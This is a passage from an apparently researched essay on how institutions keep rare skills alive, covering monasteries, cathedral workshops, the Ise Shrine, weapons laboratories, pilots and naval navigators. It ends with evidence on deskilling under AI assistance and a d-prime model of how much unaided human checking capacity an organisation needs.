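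The rule does not mention the autopilot and sets no minimum for flying by hand or navigating between takeoff and landing. Takeoffs have been a reliable source of manual practice because pilots normally may not switch on the autopilot below 500 feet, but that may change. In October, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reported plans to certify what would be the first such system on a commercial passenger jet. If automated takeoffs become common, takeoff counts will be weaker evidence of whether a pilot can fly.

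### Hands and heads

Some flying skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and move the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of which steps they had completed.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly constantly but let automation do much of the work. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator for about five hours each. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with a display showing them how to steer, then by hand without it. A second pilot sat beside them and followed instructions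 but offered no advice.

The pilots flew fairly well by hand, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the steering display off. During the arrival, pilots using neither aid strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. With so few pilots, that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and works out when to turn or descend. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised.

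| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, judge where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers scored.

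The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments fail. All 16 pilots said something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 followed it more than 300 feet away from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning that the wings were about to lose lift. Eight set it off at least four times, one of them 13 times.

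Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instruments at their airline did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Any fixed list of rehearsed emergencies, including the one for reactor operators, could have the same problem, because people can learn the items without getting better at working out what has gone wrong.

The researchers had also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5 per cent without it. Those whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. They may have lost the skill because they had stopped following what the computer was doing. But pilots who had always navigated poorly might also find it dull. Testing 16 people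 once cannot show which explanation is right, and no one knew how well these pilots had navigated before they had computers. The 1971 experiment is better evidence that such skills decay, and the 747 study is better evidence that experienced, fully licensed pilots can lack them.

If so, the airline rule mostly makes pilots practice the skill they retain best. But manual control fades too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand, following the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. They compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, followed the beams less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the same type of aircraft or time since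 flight school.

The researchers did not assign pilots to long-haul flying, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a pilot with enough flying hours will keep a skill. It is also compatible with the 747 study, which counted only large deviations from the target as errors, so a pilot could become less precise without being marked as making one.

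### Encouraging practice without counting it

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a safety alert that encouraged but did not require them to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights.

Three years later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) examined what had happened. Auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, encountered. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but admitted that nobody had checked this across the industry.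 The FAA therefore could not tell whether its alert had led to any more manual flying.

Tests did not fill the gap, because pilots could take much of them with automation on. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to avoid mistakes. Asking the pilots would not have helped much either. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Yet on a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, the pilots' average scores for manoeuvres flown on basic instruments ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land.

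The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for deciding whether pilots get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed and said a training rule it had published in 2013 would deal with the problem. The auditors were not satisfied because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

That rule has since taken effect. Airlines must now train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand, recover from a stall and cope with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that had troubled the 747 pilots. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency still lists as active guidance, tells airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and to make sure that relief pilots get practice at the controls. It also warns that pilots know many of the standard test exercises too well for them to measure underlying skill, and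 suggests surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no steering display, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control.

The guidance is still not binding, and it advises airlines not to set quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, without "validated scientific evidence". The FAA wants captains to decide case by case, which is sensible, because a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might switch off the autopilot in bad weather. Studies like Haslbeck and Hoermann's also show that recent practice matters, but not how much is enough. Even without a quota, though, an airline could record how often its pilots fly by hand, as two of the nine already did in some form. Without such records, it will be hard to gather the evidence the FAA asks for.

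Even a complete record would measure practice rather than unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task without the automated aid. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, compare the nuclear and aviation rules and argue that such rules should ensure people can find errors unaided until help arrives. They see the same problem in medicine, where doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after AI became routine. The reactor rules come closer to this standard than the takeoff rule because they combine a minimum amount of work with a yearly test and unusual events. Counting shifts or takeoffs would not reveal whether an operator or pilot had become good at the exercises and little else.

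### Navigating by the stars

To find a ship's position from the stars, a navigator measures a star's height above the horizon with a sextant and notes the exact time. The navigator then uses printed tables to draw a line on the chart that the ship must be on. A second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross. American naval officers learned to do this for generations, until satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary.

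Sources disagree about when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation. Military Times (2015) gives 1998, while Ocean Navigator gives 2006. The academy may have cut its main course in 1998 and the rest in 2006, when the Navy also ended all such training in the fleet. The Navy resumed teaching it to ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy resumed classroom teaching in the summer of 2015.

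By then the U.S. Navy was worried about the security of GPS, though it thought worn equipment, an electrical fault or a satellite failure was more likely to cause trouble than a cyberattack. Commander Ryan Rogers of the academy told Military Times that there was "no backup". Michigan Public (2016) reported that when an instructor asked 20 midshipmen whether any had ever found their position by the stars, one half-heartedly raised a hand and another wavered.

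The academy restored very little at first. According to Ocean Navigator, third-year students got a three-hour survey within a broader navigation course, and the survey did not teach the core of a celestial navigator's work. Midshipmen also encountered the subject on summer cruises, and the academy's offshore sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda. A reactor operator must work more hours each quarter than these students spent on the whole survey. The students would know that the method existed, but few could have relied on it in an emergency.

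The academy had help from the US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for commercial ships. That school had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors, Captain Timothy Tisch, shared his materials, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). The Coast Guard Academy had dropped the subject from 2005 to 2008, the U.S. Naval Institute reports, although its cadets still used sextants aboard a tall ship. Older experts were also dying. An 88-year-old named Carraway told the Los Angeles Times that "the old celestial navigators all passed away".

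The Navy also restarted celestial navigation training while GPS was still working, so students could catch sextant mistakes at once by comparing their results with the satellite position. They could not have done this if training had restarted after GPS failed.

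## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The US Navy could revive celestial navigation fairly quickly because another academy had never stopped teaching it. Other skills took centuries to come back or came back changed. The table covers the same six questions for all seven cases.

| Case | Who pays | How newcomers enter | Real work | Who tests competence | After a break | What it lost |
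| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monasteries and Vedic schools | Farmland, rulers, donors | As children or novices | Copying books; reciting at rituals | Correctors and other reciters | Euclid's proofs came back through Arabic versions | Understanding of some texts; most Vedic schools |
| Guilds and cathedral workshops | Customers; later a city, visitors, rents | Apprenticeship | Orders; repairs to decaying stone | Fellow masters; merchants | Cologne's masons relearned from old walls | Vault-building; medieval carpentry |
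| Academies | Federal and state governments | Doctorates and short fellowships | Dictionary entries | Editors and outside specialists | Veterans filled gaps in the proof about finite simple groups | Young experts on that proof |
| Living national treasures | State grants, plus customers | Masters take pupils | Performances, commissions, repairs | Expert panels, usually once | An art loses its designation when its last holder dies | The meaning of some folk dances, according to critics |
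| Ise Shrine | Taxpayers, warlords, the state; now visitors and donors | The shrine hires working carpenters | A rebuilding every twenty years | Builders compare new with old | Builders revived it after 123 years | Its exact earlier form |
| Weapons laboratories | Federal government | Graduates learn from older colleagues | Yearly assessments; small experiments | A rival laboratory | Relearning Fogbank cost a year and $69 million | Correction by nuclear tests |
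| Pilots, reactor operators, navigators | Employers, mostly because the law requires it | Licence training | Flights, shifts, simulator exercises | Employers and regulators | The Navy borrowed another academy's materials | Much unaided navigation |

A skill seems to survive only if people keep using it on real work and newcomers learn it from someone who already has it. Secure income, a purpose beyond usefulness and a second site all help, but some skills have lasted a long time without them. It is harder to tell whether outside tests keep standards up, because a decline would have gone unnoticed where there were no tests.

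### Money and motive

Monasteries could spend ten years teaching a boy because nobody had to approve their income each year. That security helps, but other institutions have managed without it. Congress votes on the weapons laboratories' money every year, and German governments have approved the academies' projects year by year since 1979/80. Even Strasbourg's cathedral workshop gets only about a quarter of its income from old property. Independent income also did not protect the English monasteries, which had far more of it than any of these institutions until Henry VIII took it all within four years.

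A guaranteed income can also make people lazy or dishonest, since they get paid either way. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) studied abbeys in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland, where some abbots and monks had enriched themselves. About a quarter of the abbeys broke up because the people running them put their own interests first. But the average abbey lasted almost 500 years, so this danger is a poor reason to refuse an endowment.

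It may matter more whether somebody else will pay when the first payer stops. Ise's rebuildings ceased after landowners stopped paying the rice levy and resumed when warlords took over the cost. The American fellowship at the Latin dictionary survived the loss of its federal grant because hundreds of classicists cared about it.

Those classicists also show that it helps to have a purpose besides usefulness. Monks copied books as worship, reciters wanted religious merit, and carpenters hewed beams by hand on their holidays because they enjoyed it. People with such motives will keep going when a purely practical funder would give up. But reactor operators don't need devotion, because the law requires their employers to pay for practice. Devotion protects only the parts of a skill that serve its purpose. Churchmen, for example, could work out the date of Easter but not prove a theorem.

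### Practice and pupils

The best evidence that practice is necessary comes from comparing skills within the same institution, where the money and motives were much the same. Strasbourg's masons kept the techniques they used for repairs but had to work out again how to build a vault. The 747 pilots flew fairly well by hand but made many mistakes when they had to navigate without the computer. None of the seven cases includes a difficult skill that people kept for generations without using it.

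Doing the work matters more than having a fixed schedule for it, since Strasbourg's masons manage without one. A fixed date or quota is most useful when nobody would otherwise order the work. The work also has to reveal people's mistakes, and the weapons laboratories have had too little work of that kind since 1992. Newcomers also learn by doing real work, so an institution that gives its routine tasks to a machine has to find other work for them.

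The path from novice to master need not be formal. Korea has official ranks and guilds had indentures, but Takami Kawai got his job at Ise after a chance conversation, and carpenters at Notre-Dame learned beam hewing from people who had taken it up as enthusiasts. The learners in all these cases had access to someone who could already do the work. Few young mathematicians learned to check the classification of finite simple groups, and the people who repaired it were veterans.

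In the mathematical model that Miton (2022) presents in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, teachers can accurately pass on skills that experts can't explain and beginners can't simply imitate. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* cites an experiment by Caldwell and colleagues in which people could learn simple knots by studying a finished knot or watching someone tie it, but needed active teaching to learn complex ones. This result is a reason to doubt that Japan's films of endangered crafts could replace a teacher, except for the easiest crafts.

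### Outside tests and separate sites

Many of these skills lasted for centuries with no judges except the people who practised them. This shows that people went on doing something, but not that they did it as well as before, so it isn't evidence against the need for outside tests. Nobody can say, for example, whether Japan's current holders are as good as those of 1955.

According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory experiments on cultural evolution, groups can improve a technique over several "generations" of participants without understanding why it works. They just need to copy only the successful solutions. But to do this they have to see which solutions succeed, and weapons assessors often can't.

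An outside inspector also needs the skill he is judging. Catholic orders have long inspected their own communities through formal audits called visitations. Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues (2014), in *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures*, surveyed 96 communities and described these audits as an important part of monastic control. Such an inspector might well catch an abbot stealing, but he would need to know some geometry to notice that a copy of Euclid had no proofs.

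A second site can supply competent judges who are independent of the first, as Livermore does for Los Alamos. It can also preserve the expertise if the first site is lost. Benedictine copying survived the loss of individual houses, while Vivarium's library was scattered. A second site is not strictly necessary, since Ise and Strasbourg have each lasted with one, but when Ise's builders resumed work in 1585, there was no other group of Ise carpenters to correct them. Separate sites are less useful if one person can close them all, as Henry VIII did with England's monasteries.

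How much contact the sites should have is a harder question. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated people who invent things along branching paths, copy others in their own group with occasional errors, and sometimes visit another group. People in a single group kept complex inventions but all followed much the same path. Many isolated groups tried more paths but kept losing the complex inventions. People did best with moderate separation.

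The board game Go fits this pattern. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that, since the Second World War, players have used the widest variety of openings when they formed many small communities. Independent workshops that meet yearly, like the cathedral workshops, seem a sensible compromise. But neither the simulation nor the history of Go shows how many sites a particular profession needs.

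### How many learners a skill needs

An institution can have all six features and still be too small to keep its expertise alive. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) suggested that Tasmanians had such simple tools because too few people had been learning from one another. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more.

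In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most of them end up worse, by a typical amount α. But their results vary, with a spread β, so a lucky or inventive learner may end up better than the person he copied. Henrich assumed a particular curve for this variation, the Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of unusually good results. Two things follow from that curve:

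- The best of N people is, on average, β ln N more skilled than the group as a whole, where ln is the natural logarithm.
- People who copy the best person end up, on average, α − 0.577β less skilled than he is.

Subtracting the loss from the advantage gives the change in average skill per generation:

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when this is zero, which happens when the number of learners is N = exp(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. The group needs about 83 learners if the ratio is 5, and about 616 if it is 7.

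Suppose people learning a skill typically score five points lower than the person they copy, with a spread of one point. A group of 83 will stay at about the same level. If the group shrinks to 40, its average will fall by about 0.7 points per generation, a decline that would be easy to miss at first. The smaller group could still improve at an easier skill. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while bone tools disappeared.

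Critics have attacked both the model and the example. Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), argued that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they needed to do. He thought people lose skills because they change their technology or their way of getting food, not because they run out of experts to copy. He also objected that the model leaves out the difference between physical skill and knowledge, and the time it takes to learn. Henrich (2006) replied that he had meant "skill" to include knowledge.

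Read and Claes Andersson later noted in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) that a society of 500 will already have about ten people in the top 2 per cent of ability. It therefore has experts to copy, and is limited by whether a more elaborate technology is worth the effort. This fits the cases here rather well, since too few people would pay for the skills that were in danger.

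Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, the size of the group makes no difference. A shrinking group can also compensate by practising more. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, and the Tasmanians went on making baskets and seaworthy canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and six of them showed no effect of population size.

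Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that learners need to copy the best person only some of the time. The threshold then stays the same, and skill changes more slowly. They added that the number of people who share information matters, rather than the census count, and that laboratory experiments support the model. Collard, a critic of the theory, had also found field evidence for it. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had richer and more complex sets of tools.

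Population size can't explain everything. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, concluded that it is untenable as the main cause but may be one of several, which seems fair. Henrich's result also doesn't depend entirely on his choice of curve. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced that curve with the ordinary bell curve and found that small groups still lost skill, though shrinking hurt them somewhat less than in Henrich's model.

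However, 83 and 616 are only examples, not staffing targets. Henrich hoped that experiments would estimate α and β for particular tools. Some of the institutions here have been smaller than 83. The Latin dictionary has about twenty staff, and the United States had about fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s. According to the formula, twenty learners can maintain a skill only if α/β is below about 3.6, and fifty only if it is below about 4.5. Perhaps these skills are easier to pass on than they look. More likely, at least for the dictionary, the real pool of learners is much larger than the staff, because universities train thousands of people to read Latin.

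A headcount can also overstate the pool of expertise, since three hundred pupils of a single master may all repeat his mistakes. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that when one person teaches many, the group behaves like a substantially smaller one.

The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. Because N enters only through its logarithm, doubling the number of learners does little for a group that is losing skill quickly. Better teaching does much more, since reducing α/β from 7 to 5 cuts the number of learners needed from 616 to 83. Drill could raise that number. If it halved the spread between learners without reducing the typical loss, α/β would rise from 5 to 10 and the group would need about 12,400 learners, because hardly anyone would surpass the teacher. This warning doesn't apply to Vedic recitation, where a pupil can at best match the teacher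 exactly.

### The institutions that failed

All seven cases come from institutions that lasted long enough to leave good records. Suppose a hundred workshops trained apprentices and ninety of them closed. A historian studying the ten that remain might conclude that apprenticeship had saved them, although the other ninety had apprentices too. Most of the Vedic schools that Patañjali counted have disappeared, and nobody can now compare their teaching methods with those of the surviving schools.

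Surviving institutions are better evidence of what an institution can do without than of what helps it last. One cathedral workshop has lasted eight centuries on a single site, which shows that a second site isn't essential. But survivors alone can't show that a feature works, because we would also need to know how often institutions with that feature failed. The evidence for practice is stronger than the evidence for the other features because it also includes skills that people lost, some of them in institutions that are still open.

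Researchers can partly avoid the problem by starting from a list that includes the failures. Rost and colleagues did this with abbeys. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) uses records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether those that demanded more of their members lasted longer. Nobody seems to have compiled a similar list of institutions that tried to preserve a rare skill. Even a good list would have a further weakness, because an institution can outlive the skill it was set up to keep.

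### Fixed skills and changing ones

Most of these institutions were trying to keep something the same. The Rigveda has a fixed text, and Ise's carpenters are supposed to copy the previous shrine. In such work, the oldest master is usually the best authority, and an old building or recording can show whether the pupils have gone wrong. People who check AI would be in quite a different position, because they would have to deal with new systems every few months.

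Smolla and Akçay (2023), in *Pathways to cultural adaptation*, simulated people who could use their limited learning time either to improve a skill they had or to learn a new one. When skills differed greatly in value and those values stayed the same, close-knit groups that concentrated on a few skills did well. When the values changed often, loosely connected groups whose members knew many different things did better.

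Close-knit groups of specialists earned the most collectively, but individuals did better by having fewer connections and learning more widely, so the groups kept breaking up. An institution that wants deep specialists may therefore have to reward them for staying in a narrow field. An institution whose subject is changing should also want some people who have learned more widely, because it can't know which specialism it will need next.

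Weapons laboratories and airlines are the closest precedents for maintaining expertise in a changing subject. Warheads age in ways that old tests did not cover, and new cockpits automate tasks that pilots used to do. Both have found that old exercises become a poor measure of competence, and the FAA now recommends exercises that include surprises. When a subject changes, examiners need to keep doing current work, or they will test people on problems that no longer arise.

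Promotion also needs more care when the subject is changing. In Korea, a master decides which pupils advance, which is reasonable if the aim is to preserve the master's version. But in a changing subject, a pupil who disagrees with the master may have noticed a change. The scholars who kept Greek geometry alive in Arabic challenged Euclid as well as translating him.

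## How AI use weakens human checking, and how large a reserve must be

The 747 pilots who struggled without their flight computer had relied on one for years. AI assistants are newer, and only a few studies have tested how well people work without AI after using it for a while. These studies give good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. The evidence on whether experts lose existing skills is mixed.

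### Doctors searching for growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a growth. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

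The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies almost doubled. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. That difference could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

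A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

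| Colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning.

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm may wear off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

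Two other studies are reassuring but weaker. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a single centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

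There is reason to suspect that doctors who use AI become worse at working without it, at least for a while, but there is no good evidence that the loss lasts. Even a temporary loss could matter to an organisation that relies on people to take over when its AI fails, because their unaided skills would be weakest when it needed them.

### Learning with a chatbot

The evidence about learning is stronger because researchers assigned access to AI at random. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had an ordinary chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor that used the same model.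 The tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the book group during practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam, with roughly 27 marks out of 100 instead of 32. Students with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher than the book group during practice and about the same in the exam.

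The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to be the main reason for the harm. It answered only about half of the practice problems correctly, but students did not do clearly worse on exam questions that matched the problems it most often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues think the students used it as a crutch, since the message they sent most often was "What is the answer?" The students did not notice that they had learned less, so an employer would learn little by asking its staff whether they are losing a skill.

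In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 people who were already programmers to complete two tasks using a library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 per cent. The AI group also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz closest to checking.

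How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
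| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. The more curious programmers may have asked better questions and would have learned more anyway.

A supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, even found a benefit. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of such experiments, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, which would put the average participant with access ahead of about 61 per cent of people who had worked without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their advantage when they had to work alone. The overview also describes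 trials with 1,222 participants in which AI harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

Together, these experiments show that asking AI for answers is a poor way to learn, but asking it for explanations can be a good one. However, the experiments are all too short to follow anyone through the years it takes to become an expert. Over those years, whether an employer gives beginners any work to learn from matters more than how they use AI.

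### Why firms may stop training checkers

The "Missing Junior Loop" that Catalini and colleagues warn of may take years to hurt a firm that automates its juniors' work. Suppose a firm has twenty experienced checkers, one of whom retires each year, and it stops hiring juniors. After five years it still has fifteen checkers. If it then resumes hiring, and training takes ten years, it will have only five left when the first new checker is ready.

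A shortage of checkers should raise their pay and attract newcomers, but trainees may not be able to wait ten years for that pay. A firm that supports them in the meantime risks losing them to a rival, as guild masters did.

Catalini and colleagues call a second process the "Codifier's Curse". When experts correct an AI system's work, their corrections become training data for the next version. That version needs fewer corrections, so together the experts reduce the need for their own work. Each expert still has good reason to cooperate, because the employer pays for the corrections and a colleague would probably supply them if that expert refused.

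Tacit knowledge offers less protection against this than one might expect, because an AI system trained on thousands of corrections may, like Polanyi's apprentice, pick up rules that the experts cannot state. Its training data would still cover only the kinds of mistake that experts had noticed. People who can recognise new kinds would remain valuable, but they would have less routine work in which to develop that ability.

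It is still unclear how fast either process is happening. Catalini and colleagues also think AI could help by giving learners simulated practice and helping them master skills faster. This seems plausible, given how much pilots and reactor operators already learn in simulators. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of verification as a public good, and to make firms liable for the rare disasters that unverified systems cause.

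### Measuring how well people find errors

Even an employer that wants to keep its checkers has to decide how much skill is enough. Gan and Gan propose a way to calculate this using d′ ("d prime"), a standard measure of detection.

The measure has to take account of false alarms as well as errors caught, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Imagine that a reviewer gives each piece of work a score for how suspicious it looks. Faulty work scores higher on average, but the scores vary, so some sound work looks worse than some faulty work. d′ is the distance between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and a higher d′ means fewer missed errors for the same number of false alarms. The formula is:

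d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 5 per cent becomes −1.645 and 90 per cent becomes 1.282. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound work has a d′ of 1.645. To catch 90 per cent of errors while still wrongly rejecting 5 per cent of sound work, she would need a d′ of about 2.93.

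Gan and Gan use the square of d′ because the squares can be added when two sources of evidence are independent. In their model, the total is 0.25 for what anyone would notice without special training, plus K for trained human skill, plus the contribution of an automated checker if one is working.

### A better checker can leave people less prepared

Human skill adds less when the automated checker is good. For a team with a K of 0.48 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, one more unit of skill catches about 160 more errors in every thousand when the checker is out of action, but only about two more when the best checker in the model is working. An organisation that pays for training would naturally buy less training after getting such a checker.

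Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that does this. It pays for practice and training, bears the full cost of every missed error, and looks for the cheapest combination over time. Its people lose 15 per cent of their skill each period unless they renew it. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The table shows what happens when each of three checkers fails after working for a long time.

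| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model, not from measurements of any real organisation. Gan and Gan chose the costs and the rate of forgetting for illustration, and other choices would give different numbers.

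The organisation in the simulation is better off with the strongest checker, with which it misses 8.8 per cent of errors over good and bad periods together, compared with 15.0 per cent with the weakest. But a low average is not enough if one error during an outage could be disastrous. An organisation facing that risk might set a minimum, such as being able to catch half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this minimum adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation already meets it. With the strongest checker it adds about 15 per cent, which seems a modest increase for more than doubling the share of errors caught when the checker first fails.

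When the simulated organisation with the middle checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm from missed errors, its people catch 23 per cent of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50 per cent. This supports liability, but even an organisation that bears all the harm may fall below a minimum that nobody requires it to meet.

Reviewers can also become more cautious during an outage. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent, its people catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start instead of 21.5 per cent. They would also reject or delay much more sound work, which may be tolerable for a week but not for a year.

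The model assumes that the checker and the reviewers supply independent evidence, which would not be true if both relied on the same faulty reference book. It also assumes that errors are no more common during an outage. A software change might disable the checker and introduce new errors at the same time, and the organisation would then need a larger reserve than the simulated one. Some tools, however, make an expert's judgement more valuable, and improving them could give an organisation more reason to train people.

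### How large the reserve must be

When a checker fails, the organisation has only its reserve until new training takes effect. Gan and Gan turn this into a simple rule with four quantities:

- K is the skill available when the checker fails.
- K\* is the least skill that will meet the organisation's target.
- q is the survival rate of skill, the share that remains after one period without new training or practice.
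- L is the training lag, the number of periods before new training first helps.

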